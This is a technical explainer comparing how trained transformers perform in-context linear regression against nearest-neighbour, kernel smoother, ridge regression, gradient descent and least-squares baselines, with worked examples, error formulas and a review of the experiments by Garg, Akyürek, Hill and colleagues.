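# Comparing in-context learners with nearest-neighbour, ridge regression and gradient-descent baselines

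## What is an in-context learner, and which methods is it compared with?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. The input, or prompt, consists of a few solved cases and one unsolved case. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a prompt for a large language model such as GPT-3: "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". The model continues with "dog". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model must work it out from the two complete pairs.

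In-context learning could work in at least two ways: the model may work out the task from the example pairs, or the pairs may only select a task it had already learned in training. Garg and colleagues asked which of these happens. The question is hard to settle for a language model because it is unclear how the tasks it can do relate to its training text. They therefore trained small transformers from scratch on problems with a known best solution, and compared the models' errors with those of textbook methods. They included nearest-neighbour averaging because they thought attention, the central operation of a transformer, might encode it more easily than least squares. A transformer that had learned only this easier method would make errors similar to those of nearest-neighbour averaging.

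### The controlled version

The experiment replaces words with numbers. It starts from a function class, a family of functions such as the linear functions $f(x) = w^\top x$. To build one prompt, the experimenters draw a function $f$ at random from the class, draw inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ at random, and compute the output for each. The prompt is the sequence

$$x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}$$

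and the model has to predict $f(x_{\text{query}})$. The hidden function is the task. For linear functions, the task amounts to the weight vector $w$, which changes with every prompt and has nothing to do with the transformer's own weights, written $\theta$ below.

Garg and colleagues count a model as able to in-context learn the class, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, if its average error over such random prompts is at most $\epsilon$. Their training procedure aims at this directly. The model makes a prediction at every prefix of the prompt: for $x_1$ with no examples, for $x_2$ after one example, and so on. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the squared error averaged over all of these predictions:

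$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_\theta(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_i, f(x_i), x_{i+1}) - f(x_{i+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

Each prompt uses a new function, so the network can lower the loss only by using the example pairs to make its prediction, not by learning one particular $w$. After training, the experimenters freeze $\theta$ and test the model on new functions. Because the loss covers every prefix, a single trained model can predict from any number of examples up to the training length, and the results in this literature are usually curves of error against the number of examples.

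### How a transformer reads such a prompt

A transformer passes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. In a language model, the tokens represent pieces of words. Here, each input $x_i$ is one token and each output $y_i = f(x_i)$ is another, padded with zeros to the length of $x_i$. A learned linear map projects both into the network's internal space.

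Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, with current vector $h_i$, one attention head computes a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((Q h_i)^\top (K h_j)\big)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp\big((Q h_i)^\top (K h_l)\big)}$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are part of $\theta$. The second formula is the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive coefficients that add up to one. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a learned linear map computes a single number from the position of $x_i$, which is the prediction for $y_i$. No position uses information from later ones, so one pass through the network gives the predictions for all prefixes.

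Garg and colleagues' standard set-up uses linear functions in $d = 20$ dimensions, without noise. Every coordinate of every input and of $w$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is from the GPT-2 family, with 12 layers, 8 heads, internal vectors of length 256 and 9.5 million parameters. Training runs for 500,000 steps of 64 new prompts each, or 32 million functions in total. The first prompts are easier, with only 11 pairs and all but 5 input coordinates set to zero. Every 2,000 steps, the prompts gain one coordinate and two pairs, until they reach 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. This curriculum makes training much faster, but at 20 dimensions it has little effect on the final accuracy.

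*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training objective and the Gaussian draws. Its main model is deeper, with 16 layers, 4 heads and internal vectors of length 512. Its problems are smaller, with 8 dimensions and 40 pairs per prompt.

### Methods that average the displayed outputs

In what follows, a prompt has $k$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$, and $\hat y$ is a method's prediction.

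Nearest neighbours, the plainest neighbour rule, averages the outputs of the $n$ examples whose inputs lie closest to the query:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} y_i$$

where $S$ is the set of those $n$ examples. (The usual name is k-nearest neighbours, but $k$ here counts the examples.) Garg and colleagues take $n = 3$. When the prompt has fewer than $n$ examples they average whatever there is, and with none they predict 0. Akyürek and colleagues also use three neighbours, and add a variant that weights each one by the inverse square of its distance from the query.

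A kernel smoother has no cut-off. It averages all the outputs, with weights that grow with similarity to the query:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x_q, x_i)}, \qquad \text{for example } K(x_q, x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_q - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights fall off. A very small $\sigma$ leaves only the nearest neighbour, and a very large one gives the plain average of all outputs. This method is called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator or kernel regression. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of kernel regression, where the kernel compares one whole prompt with another instead of comparing the query with the examples in the same prompt.

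The formula has nearly the same form as attention. If the vectors $V h_j$ carry the outputs $y_j$, an attention head returns a weighted average of outputs, with softmax coefficients in place of kernel weights. The match is exact for inputs of norm one, since then $\|x_q - x_i\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_q^\top x_i$ and the constant cancels between numerator and denominator, which leaves a softmax of inner products. For inputs of any norm, *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that a softmax attention block can represent a Gaussian kernel smoother if the inputs first pass through a suitable nonlinear embedding. The smoother measures similarity by the geometric distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity with the help of the outputs, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as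 Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that language models work in much this way. Their proposal is a form of the lookup account, on which a model combines similar cases and does not compute a rule from them.

Later proofs partly support the guess that attention learns neighbour rules easily. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, studied a single softmax attention layer trained on prompts whose correct answer is the label of the nearest example. They proved that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, gradient descent from a suitable starting point drives the training loss to zero. Training scales up the inner products inside the softmax until almost all the weight falls on the nearest example.

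Using more than one neighbour is harder for a single layer. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, proved that no single layer of this type can always return the majority label of the nearest k examples, for any odd k from three up to nearly the whole prompt, even when the distances are well separated. The layer can do it if it may write out intermediate tokens, because it can then pick and mask one neighbour at a time. The proof covers only votes between two labels in one layer and does not rule out three-neighbour averaging in a twelve-layer model, so nearest neighbours remains a fair candidate for the method Garg and colleagues' transformer might have learned.

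### Methods that fit a linear function

The other methods first compute an estimate $\hat w$ of the weight vector and then predict $\hat y = \hat w^\top x_q$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the example inputs and $y$ the column vector of their outputs.

The averaging estimator is the cheapest of them:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} y_i x_i$$

With Gaussian inputs of this kind, the expected value of $y_i x_i$ is exactly $w$, so the estimate converges to $w$ as examples accumulate, though slowly. It requires no matrix inversion, so Garg and colleagues thought it too might be easy for a model to encode. Its prediction is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i^\top x_q)\, y_i$. This is again a weighted sum of the example outputs, but it is not a kernel smoother, because the weights can be negative. If an example's input points away from the query, its output is added with the sign reversed, as is correct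 for a linear function.

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, trace it to Legendre, who published it first, and Gauss, who later justified it. In the form that matters here,

$$\hat w = X^{+} y$$

where $X^{+}$ is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse. With at least $d$ examples in general position there is a single best fit, and without noise it equals $w$. With fewer than $d$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the pseudoinverse selects the one with the smallest norm. In the standard set-up this choice is also Bayes-optimal. The examples carry no information about the part of $w$ that lies outside the directions spanned by their inputs, and since the tasks are distributed symmetrically around zero, the best guess for that part is zero.

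Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the squared error, with the solution

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, ridge regression becomes minimum-norm least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows, it pulls all the weights towards zero. The penalty helps when the outputs are noisy and an exact fit would reproduce the noise. When most of the true weights are zero, the comparison also includes the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares.

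Gradient descent reaches a fit step by step. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, it repeats

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i}(y_i - w_t^\top x_i)\,x_i$$

with step size $\eta$. This descent acts on the estimate of the task, inside one prompt, and should not be confused with the gradient descent that trained $\theta$. After one step with $\eta = 1$ it has produced the averaging estimator. If it runs on with a small enough step size, it converges to minimum-norm least squares, because every update is a combination of the example inputs and the estimate never leaves the directions they span. Akyürek and colleagues test two short versions: one step over all the examples together, and one pass through the examples one at a time.

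### Measuring error and agreement

In the standard set-up, $(w^\top x_q)^2$ averages $d$, so a method that always predicts zero has an average normalised error (squared error divided by $d$) of 1. Minimum-norm least squares has an average normalised error of $1 - k/d$ after $k < d$ examples. With $d = 20$, this is one half after 10 examples, and the error is zero from 20 examples onwards.

Equal errors do not establish equal predictions. If the right answer is 5, a method that predicts 4 and a method that predicts 6 have the same squared error, yet they are 2 apart. Akyürek and colleagues therefore measure agreement separately, by the squared prediction difference between two methods $A_1$ and $A_2$:

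$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_1(D)(x_q) - A_2(D)(x_q))^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples in the prompt, and the average is over random prompts and queries. The average does not involve the true answers. For linear tasks, they also hold the examples fixed, fit a linear function to the model's predictions at many queries, and compare the fitted weights with the other method's.

There is one case in which error does settle the matter. If $m$ is the Bayes-optimal predictor and $f$ any other method, then

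$$\mathbb{E}[(f - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(m - y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - m)^2]$$

where $y$ now stands for the true output at the query. The excess error of $f$ is exactly its squared prediction difference from $m$. A transformer that comes close to the error of least squares in the standard set-up must therefore also predict nearly what least squares predicts, on average. This guarantee lapses once the test prompts come from a distribution for which least squares is not optimal. It also gives no help in comparing a shallow transformer with one step of gradient descent, since neither is optimal.

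Agreement is most informative on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. With 20 or more noiseless examples, every method that recovers $w$ gives the same answers, so a transformer that matches least squares also matches a long run of gradient descent. With fewer examples, many linear functions fit the prompt perfectly, and the methods can differ in which one they produce. Even then, both measures compare only outputs, so a transformer would get the same score whether it reached the least-squares prediction by inverting a matrix or by an unfamiliar procedure.

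## How far apart are the methods' predictions on the same prompt?

The methods' answers differ in sign as well as size, even on a prompt short enough to solve by hand. In one such prompt, the inputs are two-dimensional, the hidden weight vector is $w = (2, -1)$, and the two noiseless examples are $(1,0)$ with output 2 and $(1,1)$ with output 1. The query is $(-1, 2)$, so the true answer is $-2 - 2 = -4$.

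### One query, six predictions

The query lies $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ from the first example and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ from the second. One-nearest-neighbour regression therefore predicts the second example's output, 1. Two-nearest-neighbour regression averages both outputs and predicts 1.5. A Gaussian kernel smoother with bandwidth 1 puts 82% of its weight on the nearer example and predicts 1.18.

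Gradient descent starts from zero weights, so its first residuals are the outputs themselves, and the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is $2(1,0) + 1(1,1) = (3,1)$. With $\eta = 1$ and two examples, the update multiplies this sum by $\eta/k = 0.5$. The weights become $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the prediction is $-0.5$. This first step gives the same result as the averaging estimator. The new weights give 1.5 for the first example, which is 0.5 too low, and 2 for the second, which is 1 too high. A second step corrects for both residuals and moves the weights to $(1.25, 0)$, which predict $-1.25$. Progress is slow after that, and the prediction reaches about $-3.49$ after ten steps and $-3.94$ after twenty.

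Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ solves

$$\hat w = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and predicts $-1$. For a general penalty the prediction on this prompt is $-(4+\lambda)/(\lambda^2 + 3\lambda + 1)$, which is $-3.13$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ and tends to $-4$ as the penalty vanishes. Least squares has two equations in two unknowns, so it recovers $w$ exactly and predicts $-4$.

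| Method | Fitted weights | Weight on output 2 | Weight on output 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two neighbours | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One gradient step | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two gradient steps | (1.25, 0) | −1 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | (1, 0) | −0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Least squares | (2, −1) | −3 | 2 | −4 |

The predictions from ridge regression and two steps of gradient descent are only 0.25 apart here, because the ridge penalty and early stopping both keep the estimate near zero. A model that predicted $-1.1$ on this prompt would be consistent with either method. The predictions from two nearest neighbours and least squares are 5.5 apart.

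### Least squares as a weighted sum of outputs

The middle columns of the table show that every one of these methods can be written as a weighted sum of the example outputs. For least squares the weights come from writing the query in terms of the example inputs:

$$(-1, 2) = -3\,(1,0) + 2\,(1,1)$$

Any linear function that returns 2 and 1 on the examples must return $-3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1 = -4$ on the query. When $X^\top X$ is invertible, the general form is

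$$\hat y = \sum_i \omega_i y_i, \qquad \omega_i = x_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

Goulet Coulombe (2025), in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*, interprets $\omega_i$ as a measure of similarity. It is the inner product of the query and the example after a change of coordinates that makes the example inputs orthonormal. On this reading, least squares is "as much proximity-based as it is correlation-based", and each prediction is a similarity-weighted average. "Average" is used loosely here, since the weights in the worked example sum to $-1$, not 1. Goulet Coulombe also notes that the weights, like those of the averaging estimator, can be negative, which no nearest-neighbour rule allows.

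A neighbour average has non-negative weights that sum to 1, so its prediction always lies within the range of the outputs it averages. On this prompt that range is 1 to 2, so no choice of distance or number of neighbours brings the prediction near $-4$. Kernel smoothers have the same limit. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) describes attention as learning the weighting function, but the limit remains as long as the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A single softmax head that averages the raw outputs therefore also predicts a value between 1 and 2. A whole transformer can predict values outside that range because it can subtract one head's result from another's.

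In the averaging estimator, each example's inner product with the query ($-1$ and $1$ here) doesn't depend on the other examples. Goulet Coulombe objects that plain inner products count the same information twice when the input coordinates are correlated. Least squares corrects for this with the matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which makes each example's weight depend on all the others. If the prompt contained only the second example, minimum-norm least squares would give its output a weight of 0.5 instead of 2. In a kernel smoother, the ratio between two examples' weights depends only on how far those two are from the query.

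Least squares also predicts by combining the outputs shown in the prompt, so a model that does this isn't necessarily a lookup device. Better evidence is whether the weights on those outputs turn negative, and whether they change when other examples are added to the prompt.

### Expected errors on random prompts

Any method can do unusually well or badly on a single prompt, so the comparison needs averages. Let the inputs be Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, as in the standard set-up, and the outputs noiseless. The query's coordinates are independent with variance 1, so the squared error of an estimate $\hat w$, averaged over queries, is $\|w - \hat w\|^2$. The normalised error is this average divided by $\|w\|^2$.

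For least squares with $k < d$ examples, $\hat w$ is the projection of $w$ onto the subspace that the example inputs span. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so this is a uniformly random $k$-dimensional subspace. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that such a subspace captures on average a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. The remaining fraction, $1 - k/d$, is the error stated earlier, which reaches zero at $k = d$.

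*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves this as part of an exact formula for any finite number of examples. The formula also has a term for output noise, which is zero here.

One gradient step from zero produces $\hat w = \frac{\eta}{k} X^\top X w$. The expected error requires two averages. The matrix $X^\top X$ is a sum of $k$ terms $x_i x_i^\top$, each with mean $I$, so its mean is $kI$. Its square contains $k$ terms of the form $\|x_i\|^2 x_i x_i^\top$, each with mean $(d+2)I$, and $k(k-1)$ cross terms with mean $I$, which add up to $k(k+d+1)I$. Expanding $\|w - \hat w\|^2$ and dividing by $\|w\|^2$ gives

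$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\,\frac{k+d+1}{k} = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{d+1}{k}$$

Duraisamy (2024), in *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent*, derives this expression, with a further term for noise, and checks it against simulations in 40 dimensions. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the averaging estimator, with error $(d+1)/k$. The step size with the lowest error is $\eta = k/(k+d+1)$, and the error is then

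$$\frac{d+1}{k+d+1}$$

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) gives the best step size as a ratio of two expectations that involve the ridge solution. With zero noise, the ratio reduces to the same scale, which is best on average but not on every prompt. In the worked example it would be $\eta = 0.4$, which moves the prediction from $-0.5$ to $-0.2$, further from the true $-4$.

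For $d = 20$ the formulas give these normalised errors:

| Examples $k$ | Least squares | Best-scaled gradient step | Averaging ($\eta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.808 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.677 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.512 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.344 | 0.525 |

The averaging estimator does worse than a constant guess of zero until the prompt has more than 21 examples, because its weight vector, though informative in direction from the start, is far too long. With one example, $\hat w = y_1 x_1$, and $x_1$ has a squared length of about 20. The smaller step size fixes this problem. Neither version reaches zero error at any finite prompt length.

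### Why neighbours do badly in 20 dimensions

Because the task is linear, the average output of a set of neighbours equals $w^\top \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average of their inputs. Averaged over tasks, the normalised error of a neighbour rule is therefore

$$\frac{\|\bar x - x_q\|^2}{d}$$

For a single neighbour, this is its squared distance from the query divided by $d$. The rule works only if some examples are close to the query.

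In 20 dimensions, hardly any examples lie close to the query. The difference between two random inputs has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance between them averages 40, and they typically lie about 6.3 apart. Copying the output of a random example gives a normalised error of $40/20 = 2$. The nearest of 40 examples is still about 4.5 from the query, by a numerical approximation. The origin is about as far away, since the typical length of an input is $\sqrt{20}$, and every linear function is zero at the origin. Copying the nearest example's output is therefore about as bad as always predicting zero.

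Averaging several neighbours reduces the error a little, because their displacements from the query partly cancel. With 40 examples, the error for three neighbours is about 0.7 by a rough estimate. Adding more neighbours eventually increases the error again. The average of all $k$ outputs has an expected error of $1 + 1/k$, because the mean input $\bar x$ is then near the origin.

Longer prompts do little to bring the nearest neighbour closer. The volume of a ball in 20 dimensions grows with the 20th power of its radius, so once neighbours are fairly close, halving the distance to the nearest one takes about $2^{20}$ times as many examples, or roughly a million. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* notes that the Nadaraya-Watson smoother is consistent, meaning that it converges to the best possible result with enough data, but this has little bearing on a prompt of 40 examples. Least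 squares needs only 20 examples because it assumes that the function is linear, which the neighbour rule does not. Under that assumption, an example on the far side of the input space is as informative about $w$ as one next to the query.

### Which prompts separate the methods

The better methods barely differ on very short prompts. After one example in 20 dimensions, least squares has an expected error of 0.95 and the best-scaled gradient step 0.955, while always guessing zero gives 1. Copying the only output has an expected error of 2, mostly because the copied value is too large. Multiplying it by 0.2 would reduce the error to 1.04. A transformer that matches least squares on such prompts may therefore have learned little more than to predict small numbers.

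The gap between the predictions of least squares and the best-scaled gradient step widens with every example until $k = d$. Least squares is Bayes-optimal in this set-up, so the difference between the two methods' expected errors equals their squared prediction difference (divided by $d$). This difference rises from 0.005 at one example to 0.177 at 10 and 0.512 at 20. It then shrinks slowly, to 0.344 at 40 examples, and falls below 0.1 only after 189. The two methods are therefore easiest to tell apart on prompts with between $d$ and a few times $d$ examples.

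The gap between the methods' predictions depends as much on the position of the query as on the length of the prompt. If the query in the worked example were $(1, 0.5)$, halfway between the two inputs, least squares would give each output a weight of one half and predict 1.5, the same as averaging the two nearest neighbours. The two predictions differ by 5.5 at $(-1, 2)$, which is outside the region the examples cover.

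Garg and colleagues include two special kinds of query in their tests. If the query repeats one of the example inputs, one-nearest-neighbour and least squares on noiseless data both return the correct output, so the test can't distinguish them. If the query is orthogonal to all the example inputs, least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero all predict exactly 0, whereas a neighbour rule still returns an average of the example outputs. An orthogonal query can therefore distinguish a neighbour rule from these linear methods, but can't distinguish the linear methods from each other.

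Any test with one-dimensional inputs is weak at distinguishing the methods. With 40 examples on a line, a query at 0 is on average about 0.03 from its nearest neighbour, so copying that neighbour's output is nearly correct. Least squares is exact after one example, and the averaging estimator has an expected error of $2/40 = 0.05$. Ridge regression and gradient descent can differ from least squares only in the size of the slope, because in one dimension there is no direction to get wrong. Curves fitted to a one-dimensional plot can therefore look much alike whichever method produced them, unless the query lies well outside the range of the examples.

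A single prompt is weak evidence, even if it is well chosen. For a weight vector of fixed length, with $d = 20$ and $k = 40$, the averaging estimator's squared error has a mean of 0.525 and, by Duraisamy's variance formula, a standard deviation of about 0.83. Averaging over 1,280 prompts, as Garg and colleagues do, reduces the standard error of that mean to about 0.02, far less than the gaps between the methods at this prompt length. They also don't have to place the query specially to keep it away from the examples, because in 20 dimensions almost every random query is far from all 40.

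## Do trained transformers predict like least squares or like a neighbour rule?

On noiseless linear problems, a trained transformer's predictions are close to those of least squares and far from those of a neighbour rule. In the standard set-up, Garg and colleagues found that their model's error stays close to that of least squares at every prompt length. Its normalised error is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, where least squares makes no error. After 40 examples, the error is about 0.7 for three-neighbour averaging and 0.525 for the averaging estimator.

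These errors therefore also measure how far the model's predictions are from those of least squares. The typical (root-mean-square) gap is about 0.63 after 20 examples and 0.11 after 40, compared with a typical output size of about 4.5.

### The slope of the prediction

If the model has fitted a linear function to the examples, its prediction should change linearly as the query moves. Garg and colleagues tested this by fixing the examples and moving the query along a random direction. With 20 or 40 examples, the prediction follows the true function $w^\top x$. With 10, it follows the minimum-norm least-squares fit, whose weights are the projection of $w$ onto the span of the example inputs. Both results hold as long as the query isn't much further from the origin than the training inputs.

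They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. For a linear function, this gradient is the weight vector. The cosine between the gradient and the projected $w$, averaged over 1,280 prompts, is close to 1 at every prompt length. From 20 examples onwards the projection equals $w$, so the gradient is closely aligned with the true weights.

A neighbour rule would fail this test because a small movement of the query usually leaves its set of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The averaging estimator has a useful gradient, but with 40 examples the cosine between that gradient and $w$ is only about 0.8. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so a method that finds the right direction but shrinks the weights too much would also pass. The low errors on long prompts rule out large shrinkage.

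### Three tests aimed at neighbour search

Garg and colleagues also tested the model on several kinds of prompt that were not used in training, three of which are directly relevant to neighbour search. The table's figures for three neighbours are rough estimates from the distance formula for neighbour rules.

| Query | Examples | Least squares | Three neighbours | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
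| Random | 40 | 0 | about 0.7 | 0.0006 |
| In a different orthant | 40 | 0 | slightly above 1 | 0.004 |
| Orthogonal to all examples | 19 | 1 | about 1.2 | close to 1 |
| Equal to one example | 40 | 0 | about 0.35 | 0.0005 |

In the first test, all the example inputs lie in one randomly chosen orthant, a region where every coordinate has a fixed sign, like a quadrant in the plane. The query can lie anywhere. With 20 dimensions there are about a million orthants, so the query almost never shares one with the examples. The transformer's error is 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40.

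This result rules out neighbour search on the inputs, since even the nearest examples now have the opposite sign from the query in many coordinates. It also rules out the averaging estimator, which relies on inputs centred at zero. In this test, its expected error tends to about 7.7 as the number of examples grows.

Under this mismatch, the transformer's error is three times the standard figure after 20 examples and nearly seven times after 40, so Garg and colleagues are too generous when they describe the model as unaffected. In 30 or more dimensions, the results on this test also vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random seed. The transformer is still far closer to least squares than to any neighbour average, but the mismatch does not affect least squares.

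In the second test, the query is orthogonal to every example input. The best prediction is 0, which has a normalised error of 1, and the transformer's error is close to that. This is evidence against neighbour rules, but it is the weakest evidence from the three tests because the margin is small, a model that ignored the prompt and predicted 0 would also reach the optimal error, and so does even the smallest transformer in the study, with three layers and 0.2 million parameters.

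The third test repeats one of the example inputs as the query. The transformer's error is 0.001 after 10 or 20 examples and 0.0005 after 40. The result for 10 examples is the most informative, because even least squares has an error of 0.5 on a random query at that length. The transformer therefore gives almost full weight to the matching example. Three-neighbour averaging would mix in two unrelated outputs, and a wide kernel smoother would mix in all of them. One-nearest-neighbour search passes this test perfectly, so the orthant test is needed to rule it out.

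### Was the neighbour baseline fair?

The neighbour rule in these comparisons is a weak baseline that always uses three neighbours and plain Euclidean distance between the raw inputs. Garg and colleagues tried five penalties for the Lasso and a grid of settings for boosted decision trees, but they don't describe a similar search for the neighbour rule.

Tuning the number of neighbours would have changed little. By the same rough estimate, the best choice with 40 examples is between five and eight neighbours, which still gives an error just under 0.7. A different fixed distance measure should not help either, because the inputs and tasks are spread evenly over all directions, so there is no reason to weight one coordinate more than another.

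A neighbour rule could predict much better if its distance depended on the prompt. If it compared inputs only along the direction of $w$, the problem would become one-dimensional and there would be many near neighbours. But it would first have to estimate that direction from the examples, which is most of what regression does. A deep transformer could in principle estimate the direction in its early layers and average similar cases in its later ones, and comparing it with a neighbour rule on the raw inputs would not detect this.

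A neighbour average stays within the range of the example outputs, whichever distance measure it uses. For a random query with 40 examples, the true answer falls outside that range in 2 prompts out of 41, because the answer and the 40 outputs are all equally likely to be the largest or the smallest value. Even with the best possible weights, these prompts alone give any such average an expected error of about 0.015, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer. In the orthant test, the answer falls outside the range in about three prompts out of ten, and the minimum error rises to about 0.24, compared with 0.004 for the transformer.

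The case against neighbour averaging therefore applies to any prediction that is a weighted average of the outputs in the prompt, not just an average over three neighbours. It doesn't rule out a model that recalls tasks from training, which is another kind of lookup.

### Agreement in eight dimensions

Akyürek and colleagues used problems with 8 dimensions instead of 20, which are easier for the neighbour rule. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01. The weights they fitted to the transformer's predictions matched the least-squares weights equally well.

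Ridge regression, one step of gradient descent and one pass through the examples one at a time all agree less well with the transformer. The two neighbour rules, plain and distance-weighted, agree least. Even in the lower dimension of 8, with 40 examples, three-neighbour averaging still has an expected error of about 0.5, by the same rough estimate as before.

On prompts with fewer than 8 examples, the transformer's predictions consistently match those of the minimum-norm least-squares fit. The match is close enough to tell the candidate methods apart. With 4 examples, the squared difference between the predictions of least squares and the best-scaled gradient step is about 0.19 on this scale, roughly twenty times the 0.01 bound.

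Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this preference for small weights comes from the training tasks, for which the minimum-norm answer is the best guess on average. A model can learn to give that answer without computing a pseudoinverse.

### "Comparable" and "orders of magnitude worse"

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a transformer of the same size as Garg and colleagues' model, with the same curriculum and number of steps, on inputs that have 20 coordinates but all lie in a 10-dimensional subspace. On new prompts of the same kind, the transformer, ridge regression and least squares have similar errors when there are too few examples to determine the answer. Once there are enough, least squares has an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. Training for two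 or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on familiar prompts, in addition to the failures they found outside the training subspace. Their measurements are compatible with those of Garg and colleagues, who plotted errors on a linear axis. On an axis from 0 to 1, the transformer's error of 0.0006 looks like zero, while the neighbour rule's 0.7 is near the top. On a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same distance, the drop from 0.7 to 0.0006 covers about three factors of ten, and the further drop to the error of least squares covers many more.

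The size of that second drop means little in itself. In exact arithmetic, least squares has zero error on these problems, so any method with a non-zero error is infinitely worse in relative terms. The error measured for least squares on a computer is rounding error, which depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The gap does show that the transformer's computation is approximate.

Ridge regression is a useful comparison because it is a regression method, yet its error in Hill and colleagues' experiments is also several orders of magnitude above that of least squares. In the standard set-up with 40 examples, ridge regression with a penalty of about one third has an expected error of 0.0006, the same as Garg and colleagues' transformer. With 20 examples, a penalty of a few hundredths matches the transformer's error of 0.02. No single small penalty matches both errors, so the transformer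 isn't ridge regression with a fixed penalty either.

The training objective is one plausible reason for the remaining error. Most of the loss comes from short prompts, which contain too few examples to determine the answer. In the standard set-up, even the best possible predictor has an average normalised loss of about 0.26 over the 41 predictions in a prompt. The transformer's error after 40 examples adds about 0.000015 to that average, so removing it would barely reduce the training loss.

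The dispute is therefore about how literally to take the comparison with least squares. An error of 0.0006 is strong evidence against neighbour averaging, but also evidence against the network containing an exact least-squares solver. Data from both groups support these two conclusions.

### Smaller models and other architectures

A small replication suggests that the match with least squares requires several layers. Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models*, used 5 dimensions and 10 examples, and trained each of their models with five random seeds. They compared ordinary softmax attention with a cheaper variant that replaces the softmax by a different non-negative measure of similarity. (They call it linear attention, but unlike linear self-attention it doesn't use plain inner products as weights.)

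| Layers | Softmax attention | Cheaper variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

These errors are normalised, and least squares again has an error of zero. Goel and colleagues did not include a neighbour rule. For their problem size, the formulas give an expected error of 0.6 for the averaging estimator and 0.375 for the best-scaled gradient step. A rough estimate for three-neighbour averaging is also about 0.6. The one-layer models are worse than all three, while the six-layer models have less than a tenth of the gradient step's error.

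Both softmax heads and the heads of the variant that needs less compute calculate averages with non-negative weights. The low errors of the deeper models therefore depend on how the layers combine these averages, and the choice between the two similarity measures matters little.

The replication is less accurate than the original. Goel and colleagues compare their results with the error of 0.02 reported by Garg and colleagues, which was measured with as many examples as dimensions. Their own prompts have twice as many examples as dimensions, and the original model's error in that setting is 0.0006. The error of their six-layer models is 50 to 60 times higher. These models had half as many layers as the original and saw fewer than a million training prompts, compared with 32 million, so the difference may reflect their smaller scale.

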